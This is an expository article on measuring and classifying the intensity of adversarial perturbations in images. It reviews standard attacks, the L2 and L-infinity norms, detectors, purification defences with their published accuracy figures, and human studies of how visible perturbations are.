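# Classifying the intensity of adversarial perturbations in images

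## Adversarial perturbations and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In image recognition, the model is typically a neural network that sorts images into a fixed list of categories. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is a pattern of small changes to the pixel values, often too faint for a person to notice. If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the model receives x + δ.

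Adversarial perturbations vary widely in size, but most detectors report only whether one is present. A small body of research, whose central papers date from 2022 to 2025, also tries to estimate the size, which is called intensity in these papers. The meaning of "size" varies with the attack and with the measure the researchers chose.

### How attacks make a perturbation

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. Against AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the search succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Some of them also fooled networks with a different design or different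 training data. The victim model is the one whose gradients or outputs are used to make a perturbation, and it need not be the model the attacker ultimately wants to fool.

The damage a perturbation does to classification depends more on its direction than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits became hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. An intensity label therefore describes how much an image has changed and doesn't measure the damage to classification.

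To find a damaging direction, an attacker usually relies on the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step along it:

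δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss L. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough to fool a model. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, then shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixel values, which is large in most images, even though no pixel value moves by more than ε. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the method gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

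Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step. The version studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts at a random point near the image and takes small steps along the sign of the gradient. Whenever a step lands more than ε from the original image, the attack projects the result back to the permitted region before continuing. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

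The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of setting a limit in advance, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and f is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. The constant c balances keeping the perturbation small against making the attack succeed, and a binary search finds its value. The parameter κ sets how confident the model must be in the wrong label. It does not set the perturbation's size, but a higher κ generally requires a larger perturbation.

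Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack because many defences had looked strong only under poorly tuned tests. The ensemble contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which minimises the size of the perturbation; and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds within the size limit ε. Croce and Hein tested 49 defended models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, with a gap of more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. AutoAttack is still the usual standard test. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that the public ranking RobustBench relies on it, but they criticise the habit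 of running it at a single value of ε.

### The L2 and L∞ norms

To a model, an image is a long list of numbers. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the list has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, and δ has just as many. A norm condenses those entries into one number. Two norms matter most here:

- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. It accumulates over the whole image.
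- The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value. It ignores how many other values changed.

Neither of them measures what people see. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and leave the search for a better one to later work. Rough guides exist for particular datasets. In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten categories. They judged an L∞ perturbation of 16/255 barely detectable, but found the subject of the picture hard to recognise at 30/255.

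The L2 norm also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most attack papers divide by 255 and work between 0 and 1. An L2 norm of 20 on the file scale is about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. Szegedy and colleagues instead used the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 norm divided by √d. Their average of 0.0065 on AlexNet would correspond to an L2 norm of about 2.5 on a 224×224 colour image.

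A simple inequality connects the two norms. No entry of δ is larger in magnitude than ‖δ‖∞, so each squared entry is at most ‖δ‖∞², and the sum of all d squares is at most d · ‖δ‖∞². The square root of both sides gives

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

For a 224×224 colour image, √150,528 ≈ 388. An L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.0314, therefore allows an L2 norm of at most 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2. The same arithmetic for other common limits, on the 0-to-1 scale, gives these ceilings:

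| L∞ limit | Largest possible L2 norm, 224×224 colour | Largest possible L2 norm, 32×32 colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 1.74 |

A perturbation reaches the ceiling only if every pixel value changes by the full amount. FGSM comes close because it is designed to change every value by that amount, but it falls short where a value is already at black or white and cannot go further. The ceiling is also useful for checking published figures. If a paper reports an L2 norm of 30 for 224×224 images with an L∞ limit of 8/255, either the norm is on another scale or it measures something other than the perturbation.

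The inequality in the other direction is much weaker, since it only guarantees that ‖δ‖∞ cannot exceed ‖δ‖₂. Croce and Hein tested one model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with an L2 limit of 3. A perturbation of that size changes each value by a little under 2/255 if it is spread evenly over 150,528 values, but it can also switch nine values from fully off to fully on. Perturbations with the same L2 norm can therefore be faint changes across the whole picture or a few conspicuous dots, so an intensity scale in one norm does not translate into a scale in the other.

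### Budget and realised size

The budget is the limit ε that an attacker sets before running the attack. The realised size is the norm ‖δ‖ of the finished perturbation. Many papers use the word "size" for both.

*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, divides attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm types. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, search for the most damaging perturbation whose size is at most ε. Minimum-norm attacks, such as Carlini–Wagner, search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image, so the size differs from image to image. AutoAttack combines three fixed-budget attacks with one minimum-norm attack, FAB, so the perturbations FAB finds may be much smaller than ε.

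Bouniot and colleagues make the same distinction between "bounded" and "unbounded" attacks, and they describe the size of a PGD perturbation as constant across images. However, PGD's projection step only guarantees that the perturbation is no larger than ε, the budget set by the attacker, and it can be smaller. The gap between the budget and the measured size can be wider still when they use different norms. For example, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a 224×224 image, the L2 norm of the perturbation can be anything up to 12.2.

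Minimum-norm attacks have no such limit to record. Carlini and Wagner used one to attack Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299×299 colour images, on 1,000 pictures. The mean realised L2 norm was 0.32 when any wrong label would do, 0.96 when the attack had to produce a randomly chosen label, and 2.22 when it had to produce the least likely label according to the model. The mean size rose about sevenfold with the attacker's goal, even though the attack, model and norm stayed the same.

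The 8-bit image format also limits such small perturbations, because a pixel value in a saved file can only change in whole steps of 1/255. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.32 can therefore change at most about 6,700 of the 268,203 values in a 299×299 picture, or 2.5%. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to whole steps before they counted an attack as a success, and warned that the rounding slightly weakens the result. A realised size measured before rounding can differ from the size in the file that a detector receives.

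The realised size of a perturbation is also a property of the attack rather than the image. Minimum-norm attacks only approximate the smallest successful perturbation, and Scionis and colleagues point out that the distance they return is an upper bound on the true minimum. Another attack, or the same one with more computation, may find a smaller perturbation that works equally well.

### Detectors that answer yes or no

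Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built one of the early detectors for adversarial images in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a trained image classifier, froze its weights, and attached a small second network to one of its middle layers. For each training image they generated an adversarial counterpart, labelled the originals 0 and the counterparts 1, and trained the second network to tell them apart. This network outputs the estimated probability that an input is adversarial. A detector that only classifies images as "clean" or "adversarial" is called a binary detector.

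The detector worked better than one might expect for changes that people cannot see. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time against attacks that pushed it below 10%. The attackers in these tests did not try to fool the detector.

Although the detector did not output a perturbation's size, larger budgets generally made perturbations easier to detect. Detectors that Metzen and colleagues trained on small budgets also worked reasonably well on larger ones, while those trained on large budgets did poorly on small ones. An experiment on ten ImageNet categories produced an exception. For an iterative L2 attack with a budget of 400 on the file scale (about 1.6 on the 0-to-1 scale), a detector trained on that budget did no better than chance,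 but one trained on a budget of 1,200 detected the weaker attack with 78% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues concluded that the small perturbations were detectable in principle and that the first detector had failed to learn the signal.

A binary detector's output includes none of this information. In training, every adversarial image was labelled 1, whatever its budget. An output of 0.99 therefore indicates near certainty that an image is adversarial, whether the perturbation is faint or heavy. Detection also does not restore the correct category. Metzen and colleagues suggested a fallback, such as requesting human intervention when a face-recognition system detects possible manipulation. That response is the same for every perturbation, and matching the defence to the strength of the attack would require more information than a binary detector provides.

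An intensity classifier estimates that strength by assigning an image to one of several classes, with class 0 for clean images and the others for different levels of perturbation size. *FAD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents what it describes as the first such classifier. Both norms defined above are functions of δ, the difference between the altered image and the original. A researcher who has just run an attack has both images and can compute δ by subtraction, but the classifier receives only the altered image, x + δ, so it is harder for it to estimate the size of the perturbation.

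## Whether different perturbation sizes call for different defences

An intensity label can raise accuracy only if the best defence against a small perturbation differs from the best defence against a large one. If one defence is the most accurate at every size, the system should use it on every image it suspects, and a binary detector is enough. Given each defence's accuracy at each perturbation size, researchers can therefore work out how much a label would help before they train an intensity classifier.

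Let A(d, k) be the classifier's accuracy on images of intensity class k after defence d has processed them, and let w_k be the share of incoming images that belong to class k. Class 0 is clean. The best achievable accuracy depends on what the system knows:

- **No label.** The system applies one defence to everything: max_d Σ_k w_k A(d, k).
- **Perfect binary label.** It uses one defence for clean images and one for all adversarial images: w₀ · max_d A(d, 0) + max_d Σ_{k≥1} w_k A(d, k).
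- **Perfect intensity label.** It picks the best defence for each class: Σ_k w_k · max_d A(d, k).

More information never lowers performance, because the system can always ignore it. The case for intensity classification depends on how much better the system performs with perfect intensity labels than with perfect binary labels. Real classifiers make mistakes, so this difference is an upper limit on the benefit.

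### Too little processing and too much

These defences use purification, which processes an image to remove the perturbation before classification. Weak processing can leave a large perturbation in place, while strong processing also removes content the classifier needs.

JPEG compression is the simplest example. It splits an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, converts each block into frequency components and rounds them, most coarsely at the high frequencies that carry fine detail. In early experiments, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that this often undid small FGSM perturbations but failed as they grew. *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because a stronger perturbation may extend into the low frequencies, which JPEG preserves. A lower quality setting would remove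 more of the perturbation, but also meaningful detail from the image.

In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018) attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with FGSM at three perturbation sizes and compressed each one to a target fidelity in decibels, where a lower figure means stronger compression. The best of their four JPEG settings was 28 dB at ε = 5 on the file scale (50.2% accuracy), 25 dB at ε = 10 (45.7%) and 23 dB at ε = 20 (36.1%). As expected, larger perturbations called for stronger compression. However, using the best setting for each size gives an average accuracy of 44.0%, only slightly above the 42.4% from using 25 dB for all three. With the newer JPEG2000 format, compressing to the smallest possible file beat every decibel setting at all three sizes.

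Diffusion purification involves a similar choice. A diffusion model is a generative network that has learned to remove random noise from images. The defender first adds noise to the incoming image x + δ,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · (x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n,

and then runs the model to take the noise out again. Here n is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The added noise is meant to drown the perturbation, so that the model reconstructs the picture without it.

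Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, analysed both sides of this choice. They proved that the distributions of noised clean images and noised adversarial images never move further apart as t increases, which is the argument for more noise. The argument for less comes from their bounds on the expected distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original:

M(t) − ‖δ‖ ≤ E‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ M(t) + e(t) + ‖δ‖

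M(t) is the smallest error any denoiser could achieve, and e(t) is the additional error of the actual model. M depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t). If pixel values followed a standard normal distribution, M would equal 1 / (1 + ratio) = 1 − ᾱ_t, so the unavoidable error would rise from almost 0 to almost 1 as noise replaces the image. However, the perturbation's size, ‖δ‖, enters the bounds in the same way at every t, so the bounds don't show how much noise suits a perturbation of a given size. That can only be determined by measurement.

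Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, list results for DiffPure, a diffusion purifier from 2022, at three noise levels on ImageNet:

| Noise level | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Under attack, 0.2 was too little noise and 0.4 too much. Clean images did best at the lowest level. With equal weight on clean and attacked images, a fixed level of 0.3 gives 60.5%, and a perfect binary label, which allows 0.2 for clean images, gives 61.1%. These figures cover a single attack budget, so they cannot show whether heavier perturbations need more noise. (The budget itself is uncertain. Pei and colleagues state 8/255, but Zollicoffer and colleagues list several of the same comparison figures under 4/255.)

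### What a label is worth with four fixed defences

Zhu and colleagues published the kind of table that the calculation needs. They used the test to support a graded defence of their own, FADDefend, but they also measured four existing defences, each with fixed settings:

- JPEG compression.
- War, which compresses the image in the WebP format and resizes it.
- ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the image.
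- DIPDefend, which fits an untrained network to the image. Such a network reproduces the main outlines first and the perturbation later, so the defence stops the fitting early.

The test set was 8,850 ImageNet pictures, and the classifier was ResNet152. Two of the four attacks, FGSM and PGD, appeared in the previous section. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step carries over some of the direction of earlier ones. The table below gives accuracies in percent, with the best defence for each kind of image in bold. The number after each attack is its L∞ budget in units of 1/255.

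| Images | JPEG | War | ComDefend | DIPDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86 | 86 | **94** | 79 |
| FGSM, 2 | 47 | **60** | 32 | 55 |
| FGSM, 4 | 45 | **59** | 19 | 45 |
| FGSM, 8 | 24 | **36** | 5 | 26 |
| FGSM, 16 | 13 | **21** | 5 | 14 |
| MI-FGSM, 2 | 74 | 79 | 56 | **80** |
| MI-FGSM, 4 | 64 | **72** | 30 | 67 |
| MI-FGSM, 8 | 40 | **53** | 9 | 43 |
| MI-FGSM, 16 | 14 | **27** | 1 | 25 |
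| PGD, 2 | 59 | **65** | 44 | 60 |
| PGD, 4 | 64 | 68 | 32 | **69** |
| PGD, 8 | 50 | 59 | 7 | **60** |
| PGD, 16 | 37 | **51** | 2 | 38 |
| BIM, 2 | 56 | **61** | 37 | **61** |
| BIM, 4 | 68 | **75** | 48 | 71 |
| BIM, 8 | 56 | **63** | 21 | 59 |
| BIM, 16 | 63 | 72 | 23 | **77** |

Suppose a fifth of the traffic is clean and a fifth is attacked at each of the four budgets. For FGSM, War is the best single defence, averaging (86 + 60 + 59 + 36 + 21) / 5 = 52.4%. DIPDefend averages 43.8%, JPEG 43.0% and ComDefend 31.0%. With a perfect binary label, the system can send clean images to ComDefend and everything else to War, which gives (94 + 60 + 59 + 36 + 21) / 5 = 54.0%. A perfect intensity label also gives 54.0%, because War is the best choice at all four budgets.

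BIM is the most favourable case for intensity. War alone averages (86 + 61 + 75 + 63 + 72) / 5 = 71.4%, and a binary label raises this to (94 + 61 + 75 + 63 + 72) / 5 = 73.0%. With an intensity label the system can switch to DIPDefend at a budget of 16, for (94 + 61 + 75 + 63 + 77) / 5 = 74.0%. The same steps for all four attacks give:

| Attack | Best single defence | Perfect binary label | Perfect intensity label |
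|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52.4% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| PGD | 65.8% | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| BIM | 71.4% | 73.0% | 74.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the binary label. That label adds 1.6 points for every attack because its benefit comes entirely from ComDefend's 8-point advantage over War on clean images, averaged over five equal groups. Leaving clean images unprocessed would raise the binary gain to 2.8 points, since the undefended classifier was right on 100% of the clean test images.

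Knowing the intensity adds between 0 and 1.0 points to that, which is a generous estimate. For MI-FGSM and PGD, the extra gain comes from differences of one percentage point between rounded figures. The calculation also assumes that the attack is known. If the four attacks are equally common and the label gives only the size, War has the highest average accuracy at every budget, so the intensity label adds nothing.

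The results also depend on the assumed traffic of four adversarial images for every clean one, a ratio few real systems would see. ComDefend overtakes War as the best single defence once clean images make up more than about 80% of the traffic, though the threshold varies a little with the attack. Under BIM, the advantage of an intensity label over a binary one shrinks from 1.0 point to about 0.01 when 99% of the images are clean.

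A wrong label can also lower accuracy by more than a correct one raises it. Under FGSM, correctly sending a clean image to ComDefend instead of War gains 8 points of expected accuracy, while mistakenly sending an adversarial image there loses 28.75 points on average. With the equal weights used above, a binary detector that is equally reliable on clean and adversarial images must be correct more than about 93.5% of the time to improve on using War for every image.

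### Defences with an adjustable strength

Four unrelated defences may be a poor test of the idea, since nobody designed them to suit different perturbation sizes. A better test would use one defence with adjustable strength, which the system could raise for large perturbations and lower for small ones.

The most complete measurements of this kind are for JPEG. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner et al., 2025) tested eight quality settings against an iterative version of FGSM on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories. The results below are for a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attack did not account for the compression. The original table labels the perturbation sizes as L2 norms, but its values match those reported elsewhere in the paper for L∞ budgets in units of 1/255.

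| JPEG quality | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 91.1 | **89.6** | 92.1 |
| 10 | 99.2 | 98.3 | **96.8** | **92.5** | 85.4 | **94.4** |
| 15 | 99.6 | **98.5** | 95.8 | 84.5 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| 25 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 56.1 | 26.4 | 73.9 |
| 50 | **99.9** | 91.4 | 61.3 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 54.4 |

As expected from the trade-off, the best quality falls steadily as the perturbation grows. A perfect binary label raises the average from 94.4% to 94.6%, and a perfect intensity label raises it to 95.5%. Most of the gain comes from knowing the intensity, unlike in the comparison of fixed defences.

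The gain is still much smaller than that from choosing a good fixed setting. Räber and colleagues used quality 25 in their main experiments because it barely affected clean images. Under the equal weights assumed here, changing from quality 25 to quality 10 adds more than 20 points, about twenty times what a perfect intensity label adds beyond quality 10. For ResNet50, the other classifier in the study, the best fixed quality averages 98.8%, and a perfect intensity label raises this to 99.0%.

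The advantage also disappeared when the attacker computed gradients through the compression step. Quality 10 was then the best setting for the vision transformer at every perturbation size, with accuracies of 35.8%, 14.5%, 4.8% and 2.1%. An intensity label would therefore have been no more useful than a binary one, and accuracy would have remained low with either.

For diffusion purification, the evidence on size is thinner. Zollicoffer and colleagues used several short rounds of adding and removing noise, and raised the number of rounds from 5 at a budget of 8/255 to 12 at 32/255. They could also compress the image beforehand with a Tucker decomposition, which approximates a large array of numbers with a few smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, against attackers who did not know about the purification, the versions with and without this compression compare as follows:

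| Budget | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 88.39% | 88.12% |
| 16/255 | 85.86% | 86.23% |
| 32/255 | 69.87% | 78.04% |

The extra step lowers accuracy by 0.3 points against the smallest perturbations and raises it by 8.2 against the largest, so a defender without an intensity label could leave it on permanently and lose very little. Clean accuracy supports the same conclusion, since it stayed between 88.4% and 90.4% for all six configurations. The comparison is imprecise because the noise settings also differed between the two columns and each configuration appears at only one budget. The table therefore doesn't show how the strongest configuration would have done against a faint perturbation.

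Some recent designs reduce the trade-off, which makes a perturbation-size label less useful. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than earlier purifiers but steers the reconstruction back towards the incoming image. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose and then fell as the noise increased, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The best noise level was the same for an L∞ attack and an L2 attack, but the best point to stop steering differed. The paper tested one perturbation budget in each norm.

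The realism of a learned image compressor, meaning how closely its output resembles natural photographs, also seems to need no adjustment for perturbation size. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared low and high realism in a compressor called CRDR, using a 400-step PGD attack that computed gradients through the compressor. High realism did better on clean images (62.0% against 46.1%) and at every budget tested, from 2/255 (36.9% against 19.6%) to 16/255 (1.3% against 0.3%). They contrast this with distortion, where too little preserves the perturbation and too much makes the image unrecognisable.

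A purifier can also avoid choosing a strength by using several at once. *TARO* (Wesego, 2026) combines high noise levels, which supply the overall structure with less influence from the perturbation, with low ones, which restore details specific to the image. Every image gets both, so the method needs no intensity label.

The strongest argument for adjusting the defence is that the best noise level differs from one image to the next. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* and built a method called SSNI on it. But two images with perturbations of the same size can need different amounts of noise because their content differs, so an intensity label captures only the variation that depends on perturbation size.

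### Other uses of an intensity label

An intensity label might be useful even if it doesn't change the choice of defence. A system could process images with faint perturbations as usual and reject those with strong ones, on the assumption that it would probably misclassify them anyway. The figures from Zhu and colleagues support this for some attacks. If War is the only defence and the system rejects adversarial images with a budget of 16, accuracy on the remaining ones rises from 44.0% to 51.7% for FGSM and from 57.8% to 68.0% for MI-FGSM. For BIM it falls slightly, from 67.8% to 66.3%, because War was better at recovering images with a budget of 16 than those with a budget of 2.

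The same problem arises when deciding which alerts people should review first. After War, the classifier was still wrong on 79% of FGSM images at a budget of 16 and on 40% at a budget of 2, so a reviewer would find more errors by starting with the strongest perturbations. With BIM, the rates were 28% at a budget of 16 and 39% at a budget of 2, so it would be better to start with the weakest. Without a defence, perturbation size made no difference to accuracy, which all four attacks reduced to zero at every budget.

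Saving computation is a more promising use, because defences differ far more in running time than in accuracy. In *Keep It Real*, a diffusion defence from 2023 took over 60 minutes to process 100 images on a consumer graphics card, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds for the same number. Under a short PGD attack at 4/255, the diffusion defence was 42.2% accurate and CRDR was 35.9% accurate. A system that sent 5% of its images to the diffusion defence and the rest to CRDR would average about 1.8 seconds per image, instead of at least 36. If nearly all the traffic is clean, a binary detector can provide most of that saving, and an intensity label helps further only if many of the adversarial images are faint enough for the faster defence to handle.

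Purifiers can also save computing time without a separate label. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) presents a method for protecting an image generator, not a classifier. It purifies an image in repeated rounds and stops when a measure of remaining disturbance falls below the average for 1,000 clean pictures, so images that are already clean need fewer rounds. Faster purifiers also leave less time to save. On a data-centre processor, the purifier from Nguyen and colleagues took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 47 seconds for the same 2023 defence.

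## Defining the intensity classes

An intensity classifier learns whatever distinctions are in its training labels, so researchers have to define each class before training the classifier. Otherwise, an "intensity of 2" can mean different things in two papers.

### What the label records

"Intensity" has at least five possible meanings:

- the budget ε that the attacker set
- the realised size ‖δ‖ of the perturbation
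- how visible the change is to people
- how much it harms the victim model's accuracy
- which defence the image needs

The budget is the easiest to record, because the person who generates the data chooses it. Researchers used such labels before FAD appeared. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) sorted adversarial images by attack algorithm and settings, and *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) estimated the parameters behind gradient-based attacks. The classes in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) combined the algorithm with the value of ε. The network could identify these classes from the true perturbation, but it could identify them from the attacked image alone only when the perturbation was large.

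For an L∞ attack with a fixed budget, the realised L∞ size is usually close to the budget. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured the stored images from an attack with a budget of 8/255. The largest change was exactly 8/255 for every combination of model and dataset, and the averages were just below it.

A minimum-norm attack has no budget to record, and the confidence setting κ of the Carlini–Wagner attack cannot replace one. Reaching a given κ may take only a faint change to an image near the boundary between two categories but a heavy change to another image. Yang and colleagues list their Carlini–Wagner images at an intensity of 2.0, the same as one of their PGD levels. Only the measured norms could confirm that the two sets are comparable.

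The harm a perturbation does depends as much on the model under attack as on the perturbation. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran AutoAttack against classifiers of bird species. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 fell from 73.7% to 0.15%. The accuracy of a ResNet50 trained on adversarial examples, by a method called friendly adversarial training, fell only from 53.2% to 44.0%. Even at 8/255, this second model classified 5.6% of the images correctly, more than the ordinary one did at 1/255.

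A larger budget can do less damage to the same model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read marks on ballots, and the robustness of a VGG-16 network was 0 at a budget of 64/255 and 0.453 at 255/255.

The word "strength" can also mislead. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) uses "adversarial strength" for a property of the classifier. For a linear model, this property depends on the angle between the model's weights and those of a reference classifier that assigns each image to the category whose average image is nearest.

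The realised size of the perturbation is the best default basis for the classes, unless the purpose is to predict what people will notice. Anyone who has both the original and the perturbed image can compute it, and it does not depend on the defences or the classifier. Labelling each image with its best defence would be the most direct guide to action, and a selector can learn these labels from records of which defence worked on which image. But the labels go out of date whenever someone changes the defences or the classifier behind them.

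### Classes based on what people notice

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures of birds at 224×224 pixels. There were ten birds, each in one clean version and four versions attacked with L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw examples of clean, faintly perturbed and heavily perturbed images, then judged whether each picture was perturbed. They did poorly on the small perturbations but spotted more than half of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

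These results suggest three visibility classes for images of this size: usually missed (up to 2/255), often noticed (around 4/255) and usually noticed (8/255 and above). Redgrave and Czajka conclude that the faint attacks are more dangerous, since a human operator could catch the others. A system built on this reasoning would use automatic defences only for the perturbations that people miss.

The study's design makes its exact detection rates hard to generalize. Forty of every 50 pictures were perturbed, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would have detected every one. The detection rates therefore mean little without the rate of false alarms on clean pictures, which Redgrave and Czajka plot alongside them. Each bird also appeared in all five versions, which may have helped people compare them.

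Other studies set the threshold differently. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested perturbations that protect photographs of faces from misuse by image generators. Twenty-six volunteers saw the original and perturbed photographs side by side, and either picked the one they thought was perturbed or answered that the two were the same. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on models that process both images and text. It showed people one image at a time, and half of the images were unperturbed.

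| Study | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | a majority | over 80% | not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

The face study treats a score of 35% as chance because there were three possible answers. But one of them, "both are the same", was always wrong, and it is the natural answer for someone who sees no difference. If most participants who saw no difference chose it, a score of 35% would mean that some participants noticed the change.

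Visibility at the same budget also varies with the attack. In a second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks*, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. These figures measure relative visibility rather than detection rates, because every image was perturbed and everyone had to pick half.

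Printing also changes which perturbations people notice. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts looked at printed adversarial images and voted on which noise levels were imperceptible. They chose 16/255 in the L∞ norm and 2 in the L2 norm. On a screen, 16/255 was plainly visible to the 36 people who graded image pairs for *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019). Their average grade was below 2 at budgets of up to 8/255 and above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255, on a scale where 2 means perceptible and 3 means perceptible and annoying.

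Some papers replace human observers with a computed similarity measure, such as LPIPS, which compares two images using features from a neural network. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 (standard deviation 0.07) at 8/255, 0.24 (0.13) at 16/255 and 0.40 (0.16) at 32/255. These ranges overlap, so many images would fall into different classes under LPIPS than under the budget. *RAID* also warns that people may still see the change when the distance is low.

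Even a perturbation that nobody notices can affect people. Google DeepMind (2024) describes experiments in which participants saw two altered versions of a picture, neither of which looked like a cat, and had to say which was more cat-like. Most felt that their choice was arbitrary, yet they picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) published the underlying research in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. "Usually missed" is therefore a more accurate class name than "harmless to people".

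### Norm, scale and resolution

A label based on realised size needs a norm. The L2 norm reflects how many pixel values changed, which the L∞ norm does not, but it also grows with the size of the image. Dividing it by √d removes that growth and leaves the root-mean-square (RMS) change. In grey levels, the whole steps from 0 to 255 in an image file, it is

r = 255 · ‖δ‖₂ / √d

with ‖δ‖₂ on the 0-to-1 scale. For a 224×224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an L2 norm of 1 gives r = 255 / 388 ≈ 0.66 grey levels. For a 32×32 colour image, √d is about 55.4, and an L2 norm of 0.5 gives r = 127.5 / 55.4 ≈ 2.3. The perturbation with half the L2 norm changes a typical pixel value 3.5 times as much. Class limits in the L2 norm therefore apply to one resolution only. To move a limit from 224×224 to 32×32, a researcher has to multiply it by 32/224, which turns 1 into 0.14.

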